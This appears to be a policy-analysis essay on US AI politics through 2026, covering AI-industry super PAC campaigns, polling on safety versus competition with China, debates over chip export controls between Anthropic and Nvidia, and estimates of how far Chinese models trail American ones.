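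This shows that the slogan can attract clicks, but it is weak evidence of support for the group's policies. Some people may have signed up because they wanted AI regulated. The group declared in one advertisement that "Congress must act now" and in another asked people to support Trump's call for a national standard. Neither the group nor its affiliates had explained in any detail what that standard should require. A form letter on the group's website asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

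Other groups took the China argument to the public. Axios (2025) reported that the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran a television advertisement with the line "America can't lose this race to China". Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a $100 million midterm campaign for Trump's AI agenda. According to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*, that agenda includes stifling state safety laws and surpassing China.

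By the end of August 2026, Build American AI had turned to a domestic subject, data centers, as opposition to them was becoming a major election issue. The group had about $50 million and was preparing to spend millions defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

### The race in New York's 12th district

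Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in Manhattan who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The group's leaders said the bill would help China win.

Leading the Future opposed Bores in the Democratic primary, and Public First supported him. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, 42 percent of the $50.7 million that Sledge found they had spent on all the primaries. Bores lost in June 2026.

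Some of the ads against Bores had nothing to do with AI rules. Leading the Future's network attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software the immigration agency ICE uses. This was a sensible way to reach Manhattan Democrats, but it was odd because one of the group's backers co-founded Palantir.

The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters accept the China argument. Democrats were choosing among several candidates, on many issues, after both sides had spent millions of dollars on advertising. The race may still affect legislation. A state legislator considering sponsoring a safety bill now knows that doing so could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, and that the other network's money might not be enough to win.

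### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against midterm candidates and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat, Ben McAdams, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another calling a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

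China appeared in at least one candidate advertisement. CNN reported that American Mission ran a spot for Gober's primary campaign that talked about "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China. The spot did not mention AI, so Republican primary voters could hear a familiar appeal to national strength without learning that the advertiser wanted to limit AI regulation.

The networks also avoided most of the closest races. Five days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent modestly on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular the industry had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a nonprofit that monitors corporate influence, thought the companies had underestimated how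 much people despised data center construction.

Another plausible explanation is that money goes further in a safe seat's primary, which decides who goes to Congress and draws fewer voters than the general election. A group that wants allies in both parties also has little to gain from helping one party defeat the other. Both explanations could be true, since a network that spent heavily in primaries had less need to spend in November.

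Leading the Future may have dropped the China argument because AI policy, whichever side raised it, moved fewer votes than Trump did. This is a more likely explanation than voters having rejected the argument, because Public First's super PACs also left AI out of many of their advertisements, even though around 80 percent of Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules.

The China argument was more obviously useful with officials than with voters. The groups used it in announcements that politicians and journalists would read, and Build American AI used it to compile a list of supporters that it could show to Congress. A legislator who opposes an AI bill needs a public reason, and national security is easier to defend than fear of a super PAC. Voters did hear the argument from Trump, who resisted calls for a slowdown by saying that China would gain an advantage.

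### What Americans choose when pollsters ask

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed in developing AI. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that would manage AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach and 2 in 10 chose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

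Support for speed was lower still in polls that did not mention China. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 86 percent thought companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 percent disagreed. It also found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

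In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research stated the tradeoff more explicitly, asking 2,702 registered voters whether they would prefer stricter rules even if these might give China the lead in AI. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority said yes. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats and independents.

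Respondents were most divided in a Politico poll from September 2026. About 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind was acceptable to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026), summarizing the poll in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, noted that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

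| Poll | Date | Who answered | What caution might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025 | Adults | Slower development | 80% for rules, 9% for speed, 11% unsure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults | Slower development | 86% for standards, 9% against |
| Balara (Fox News) | December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Speed that would keep the US ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
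| Swartz (Change Research) | April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Possibly the lead in AI, to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard (Politico) | September 2026 | Americans | Possibly falling behind | Split |

Support for caution generally seems to fall as the question makes the downside clearer. In the Fox News question, a voter could choose the careful approach and still believe that the United States would stay ahead. That was harder in the Politico question, which was also about slowing down, a larger step than adopting rules. A voter might accept an independent safety test but refuse to let the whole industry fall behind.

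But these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer choices (Gallup, for example, let people say they were unsure). A better test would randomly give half of one sample a question that mentions China and the other half the same question without the mention.

In a survey that was online by July 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. The group reported that the share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, but that 50 percent still preferred limits. The message clearly had an effect, although asking the same people twice may exaggerate it, since some will guess what the pollster expects. Respondents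 also heard no reply to the message, though they probably would in a real campaign. Opinions may also have changed since the survey.

The sponsors' politics don't seem to explain the preference for caution. According to TIME, an earlier poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that a large majority was skeptical of racing China without domestic rules. But Gallup and Fox News also found a preference for caution. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in its technological competition with China, and Fox News has a largely conservative audience.

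### How much voters care about the lead

Americans care about staying ahead, but they care more about keeping AI under human control. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026, about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half rated competition with China that highly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about human control but differed sharply over competition with other countries (Labow, 2026). Even among Republicans, 54 percent thought AI was developing too quickly.

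The partisan gap also appears in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults. It found that 54 percent of Republicans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over holding this view compared with 26 percent of those under 30. The China argument therefore has its most receptive audience among older Republicans, so its use in a Texas Republican primary is unsurprising.

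Many voters also disagree with the companies about which country is ahead in AI. In the Pew survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. OpenAI and other companies usually warn that a rule could make the United States lose its lead. Someone who believes China is already ahead may find that warning more alarming, or may conclude that light regulation hasn't worked.

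People can want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI and still support regulation. In a March 2025 survey by Change Research, majorities supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that only 13 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 thought the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three-quarters of them wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow.

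These people could accept the first premise of the China argument, that the contest matters, and still reject the third, that a safety rule would slow American developers much. Or they may reject the fifth and think an AI accident would be worse than losing the lead. A poll with only two choices can't distinguish between these views. It also can't show that the voters are right, because most have no way of knowing how long a particular rule would delay a model.

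*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested opinion in seven countries, including the United States and China, with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a policy and measure how each one changes support. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. International rules would answer the complaint that regulation binds only American companies, if China complied with them. China was among the countries with the most support for regulating AI, though public opinion has less influence on the government there.

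### Brockman's call for safeguards

In October 2026, Brockman called for safeguards on AI. Reuters contrasted this with the record of Leading the Future, a group he helps fund that opposes regulation. By then, leaders of several frontier developers were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

Brockman's two positions may be compatible. He could want safeguards but think that Congress should write them or that companies should adopt them voluntarily, and Leading the Future says it objects to a patchwork of state laws. But the group has not proposed any federal rules, which makes a preference for them less convincing.

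OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 makes the group's campaign harder to explain. OpenAI endorsed the law a month before the New York primary, while the group, which is funded by OpenAI's president, was spending to defeat a sponsor of the milder RAISE Act.

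## Why do some developers want both safety rules and tight export controls?

Some companies that warn about China also support regulation. Anthropic, which helps fund the Public First network, wants the United States to stay far ahead of China and also wants binding safety rules for itself and its rivals. A company's position on safety rules at home does not determine its position on selling chips to China. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia have each combined positions on the two issues differently.

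| | Wants tighter limits on chips for China | Wants to sell more chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| Supports binding safety rules | Anthropic | None of the three |
| Opposes state safety rules | OpenAI in 2025 | Nvidia |

Anthropic opposed the moratorium, supported SB 53 and asked the White House for stricter export controls. OpenAI also asked for tighter controls on China in March 2025, but wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models. It has since moved toward Anthropic's position on rules by endorsing Illinois's SB 315 and asking California to strengthen SB 53.

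Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told reporters in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry and harm national security. He preferred a single federal rule, so Nvidia belongs in the bottom row for opposing state laws, not all regulation. In April 2026, Huang said that conceding the Chinese chip market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

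The position in the empty cell is also coherent. Someone might want strict rules for American developers but think chip controls antagonize China and make a joint safety agreement less likely.

### Amodei's case for chip controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his case for controls in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Some people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. The opposite view came from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, who reasoned as follows:

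1. Training a model with more computing power makes it better, and the improvement is fairly predictable.
2. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. Amodei guessed that costs fall about fourfold each year. But companies spend the savings on better models, so they want more chips, not fewer.
3. DeepSeek was on this trend. It had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a lower cost.
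4. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Amodei thought companies would most likely build it in 2026 or 2027.
5. China could not soon make enough good chips itself, and it could not smuggle in millions. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide trade on that scale but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

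He concluded that well-enforced controls would determine whether China had such AI. If it did, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take a commanding lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. Otherwise, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

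404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarized this as a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by Chinese. The summary is blunt, but it identifies a gap, since Amodei did not consider the possibility that both countries would agree to wait.

The essay is about military power and does not discuss safety testing or regulation of American companies. Someone who opposes every safety rule could accept all five steps.

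In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) turned the essay into detailed requests. The main one concerned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China and that the controls did not cover. The H20 looked safe to sell because it was worse than Nvidia's banned H100 for the first stage of training, but it was very good at generating text. That made it valuable for reinforcement learning, which developers now used to improve models by having them produce many answers and learn from the successful ones.

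Anthropic also worried about smuggling through third countries. Under the Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a second-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the United States before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, had asked the government to loosen the rule.

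In the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute and to build its own capacity to test powerful models, both foreign and domestic. Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if the evidence showed such risks, but it did not call for mandatory tests right away. OpenAI's submission proposed only voluntary tests.

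In its submission, Anthropic pointed out that an adversary who stole one frontier model would get the benefit of chips it could not buy. A safety rule that makes developers secure their models therefore also helps keep export controls effective. Other safety rules, such as a duty to report incidents, have no such direct connection to competition with China.

### How a longer lead could buy time

Amodei opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* op-ed in June 2025 and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. After the White House published its Action Plan that July, Anthropic praised much of it but called strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it warned that without such a law, developers might cut back their own safety disclosures to compete.

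Amodei connected safety rules and export controls most clearly in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully, and that common rules could then manage the race among their own companies.

Export controls can make up for the delay caused by a safety rule, because the remaining lead is *L* − *d* + *c*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States is six months ahead (*L*) and a rule delays its developers by two months (*d*). The lead falls to four months. If controls also delay Chinese developers by eight months (*c*), the lead grows to twelve. Someone can therefore accept that the contest matters, that the lead is small and that a rule would slow Americans down, and still support the rule.

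Anthropic developed the idea in *2028* (2026), a post published in May that described two possible versions of the year 2028. The company estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's and thought stricter controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. China would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules.

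In the other version, Chinese developers are close behind. Anthropic warned that companies in both countries would then feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Since 2024, opponents of state safety laws in the US have repeatedly cited the country's small lead, which supports the warning about governments.

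Anthropic ends its May post by asking the government to close gaps in the chip controls, stop Chinese developers from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad. None of these is a safety rule for American developers. Anthropic has asked for such rules elsewhere, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that Amodei differed from the rest of the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting before release. But legislators who granted every request in the post would lengthen the American lead without requiring anyone to use the extra time for safety.

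### Would developers use the time for safety?

American frontier developers compete with one another at least as closely as with Chinese companies. If China fell two years behind, OpenAI could still be only weeks ahead of Anthropic or Google, and each would have the same commercial reason to hurry. Chip controls don't remove that reason. Anthropic's two policies therefore depend on each other more than its May post suggests. Controls might give the country time, but only a rule or an agreement that binds all the leading American companies would stop them from using it to get ahead of one another.

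The case for controls also contains a tension between keeping a lead and using it for safety. Anthropic expects a lead to last because developers with more computing power can run more experiments, find better methods and use their models to build the next ones. That requires them to keep developing better models, and chips and time spent on safety research can't be used to widen the lead. A 24-month lead might be long enough for both, but developers with a three-month lead would have to choose between them.

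Anthropic's best example of a lead used for safety is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. In April 2026 the company released it only to selected partners. One of them, Mozilla, fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser that month than in all of 2025. Limiting the release would have achieved much less if a Chinese developer had already released a similar model. The episode shows that a lead can give defenders time, but not how much time or whether another company in Anthropic's place would have done the same.

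In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. The company argued that pausing while less careful developers continued could produce a world that is "less safe", according to Foxxelabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*.

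This resembles the fifth premise of the China argument, with rival developers in place of China. It may be correct, because if the most careful company stops and nobody else does, companies that take fewer precautions will lead the field. But any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop. The change also came while American developers were ahead of Chinese ones, so a lead did not by itself make a voluntary pause feasible.

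Employees have complained about the same pressure. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reported. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a situation in which no lab could risk slowing down alone.

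*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic organized by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, came out on November 18, 2026, two days before the company's shares were due to start trading (one day, by some accounts). Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They include safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

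According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers made three more specific charges. They said that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it, that it weakened its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement does not mention China or chips, but the first two charges are directly relevant to the idea of buying time. A company that promotes faster self-improvement to investors is telling them that it will use its lead to make its AI more capable.

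The charge about lobbying is partly fair. In 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to narrow SB 1047, and several of the amendments he accepted that August followed its suggestions. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which was more favorable than anything OpenAI, Google or Meta said about it. It later supported SB 53 outright. Overall, Anthropic has favored lighter rules than many safety advocates want, but stricter ones than most of its competitors do.

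Anthropic has also proposed a way for developers to avoid pausing alone. DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark argued for a temporary slowdown or pause in frontier AI development. Under their proposal, leading laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this could work only if both the United States and China took part.

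### Do controls slow China or help its chip industry?

Critics argue that export controls push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replied in the May post that China had launched its main programs to support chipmaking years before the controls began. It cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and they struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Executives at Chinese AI companies have called the shortage of chips a major constraint.

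Those figures show that Chinese chipmaking is far behind, but they cannot show where it would be without the controls. Limits on chipmaking machines hold Chinese manufacturers back, but limits on finished chips help them, because Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from someone else.

Which effect matters more depends partly on when very powerful AI arrives, so people who agree about China can still disagree about the controls. Anthropic expects it by 2028. If that is right, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2035 would be too late to change the outcome, and the short-term shortage matters more. If progress takes much longer, the United States may have given up a market and ended up with a stronger competitor.

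The controls also take time to work and are easy to get around. DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on Nvidia H800s, which it had probably obtained before an October 2023 rule banned them, as Clark (2025) told Congress in written answers. Chinese companies have since rented banned chips in other countries, which was legal because the rules covered chip sales, not remote use. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The alleged amount exceeds the $1 billion Amodei thought smugglers could hide, although investigators did detect it.

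Anthropic says these gaps, together with distillation, explain why Chinese models remain close to American ones. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. The technique is common, but Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it on a huge scale.

This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, because supporters can credit the controls when Chinese developers fall behind and blame loopholes when they catch up. A better test would be to close a large loophole and see whether the gap between American and Chinese models grows. The government began to do that in November 2026.

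### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Huang drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He wanted the world's AI developers, including Chinese ones, to build on American chips and software. He argued that if Nvidia left China, Huawei would take over the market there, use the revenue to improve its products and eventually sell them everywhere else. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

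Brad Smith of Microsoft had made a similar argument about countries such as Poland and India. Huang's version is riskier because it covers China itself. Selling American chips abroad may keep customers from buying Chinese technology, but when the customer is Alibaba, the chips also help it train a better model. Selling advanced chips to China could therefore increase America's share of the world market while shrinking its lead over Chinese models.

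Huang had considerable success with President Trump. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales again that summer in exchange for a share of the revenue. After a summit with President Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a more powerful chip. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications case by case. It collected its share through a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

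The House Foreign Affairs Committee later published the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that both are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military ties. Almost 580,000 of the chips were Nvidia's, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). Companies had requested 3.4 million. Approving all of them would have given China the millions of chips that Amodei had said would determine which of his two worlds came about, although the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product.

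U.S. records marked the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, so slow paperwork in Washington may explain some of the delay.

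The Chinese government was the larger obstacle. Reuters reported that by early November it had withheld permission for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October. That would be $4,000 for each chip in Hong Kong, far below the price of an H200, so either Nvidia booked many of the sales in other periods or the 600,000 figure is too high.

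Beijing's refusal weakens Huang's argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chips. If he is right, a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips fails. The refusal also suggests that China's drive for self-sufficiency no longer depends on American controls, since it continued after Washington relaxed them. But Beijing may have learned from the earlier controls that it couldn't rely on American suppliers. If so, selling the chips now would not undo the effect that critics had warned about.

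### The rule of November 2026

On November 17, days after Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The government had filed a stricter export rule the day before, and it took effect on November 19. Data centers anywhere now need a license to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass them on to China.

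The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. Anthropic had asked for this in May. Many members of Congress also wanted tighter controls, so the rule isn't proof of Anthropic's influence.

The new rule favors American companies over foreign ones, because qualifying buyers with American headquarters don't need a license in the five countries. A Malaysian cloud company has to apply for one, while an American competitor building nearby may only need its supplier to report the sale. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, Technopolis News reported. Kress expected demand for newer chips to make up for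 any loss.

### Can the United States agree with a country it is trying to hold back?

The pause that Favaro and Clark proposed needs China's cooperation, but Anthropic also describes a Chinese lead as one of the greatest threats to a safe transition to powerful AI. The company sees no contradiction between these positions. In the May post, it supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and argued that such talks would be most productive while the United States had a large advantage. It said its concern was with the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, not the Chinese people.

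Developers who want both argue that a country with a large lead can slow down without losing it, and has something to offer in return for cooperation. But China would have little reason to accept a pause that kept it two years behind. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to this worry. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control. The two countries signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. These precedents don't suggest that a wide lead makes agreement easy, though AI differs in many ways, and a lagging country might welcome a pause if it feared what the leader was about to build.

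Export controls could help win China's cooperation if the United States were willing to trade them away, for example by allowing more chip sales in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centers. Anthropic's requests instead point toward controls that keep getting tighter. If China expects the controls to stay no matter what it does, it gains nothing by cooperating.

In September 2026, shortly before planned talks between Trump and Xi, Amodei published another essay calling for stricter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also warned that AI agents might dominate the internet within months unless developers slowed research, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry responded by criticizing fear-mongering and confrontation, and called for cooperation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven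 by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless".

The angry reaction in China shows that critics there can use Amodei's position on chips to dismiss his warnings about safety. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reported that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications expert, called the proposals biased and contradictory while saying that the major AI powers needed to agree on safety. The anger of Chinese officials does not prove that Amodei's wording did any damage, because they would object to chip controls however politely an American company asked for them.

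### What Anthropic gains and gives up

Liu Shaoshan, a director at a Shenzhen AI institute, suggested to Global Times that Amodei was trying to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei wanted to consolidate control over AI, according to ChinaTechNews.

Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on Chinese developers. Chip controls slow competitors such as Moonshot. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, ranked above most American models when it came out in July 2026. When chips are scarce, the controls also leave more for American buyers. A crackdown on distillation would protect the models Anthropic sells.

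*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft signed an open letter that July supporting open models. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and was worried about authoritarian governments and misuse, as quoted by Willison. Companies also have different commercial interests in open models, which are low-priced competition for those that sell access to closed models but create demand for those that sell chips.

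Some of Anthropic's decisions have cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that were more than 50 percent owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operated. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the lost revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so it gave up perhaps a few percent of its sales, some of which would have gone to competitors. A company that cared only about profit would have had little reason to do this on its own while OpenAI and Google were free to keep similar customers. But the ban also benefited Anthropic by making distillation harder.

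Supporting SB 53 is weaker evidence of sincerity than supporting mandatory vetting before release, because Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires. Mandatory vetting could delay Anthropic's own products, although a large company can absorb that delay more easily than a small one.

Anthropic has also found that it can't control how officials apply the idea that AI is a security matter. Its 2025 submission asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own latest models. According to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in one of those models, Fable 5.

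## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

Supporters and opponents of safety rules mostly agree that the American lead over China is a matter of months. Whether a rule would eliminate that lead depends on how long it is and how much the rule would slow American developers. Researchers have measured the lead many times, but hardly anyone has tried to measure the slowdown.

### How far ahead are American models?

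CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. CAISI used the test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two.

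DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of only about two months, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in CAISI's comparison. On PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent. A test can't show how far apart two models are when both get nearly everything right, and developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not choose them because DeepSeek did badly on them. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar pattern across 17 tests, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

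A more recent estimate of the lag is much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first publicly available closed model with the same score as the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index that covers several years of releases. It was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days.

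The gap may be shorter than 64 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on October 23, so Kimi had matched Fable 5.1 within 52 days. On another index from the same testing company, Kimi scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on its general index since January 2026. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, as Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, reported for Epoch in October. Britain's AI Security Institute measured four to seven months in the same field, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

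| Estimate | Chinese or open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields, some non-public | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
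| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |

These figures can all be right, since they describe different models, skills and dates. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, put American laboratories' lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published that November. Three and eight months are reasonable low and high values for testing the China argument.

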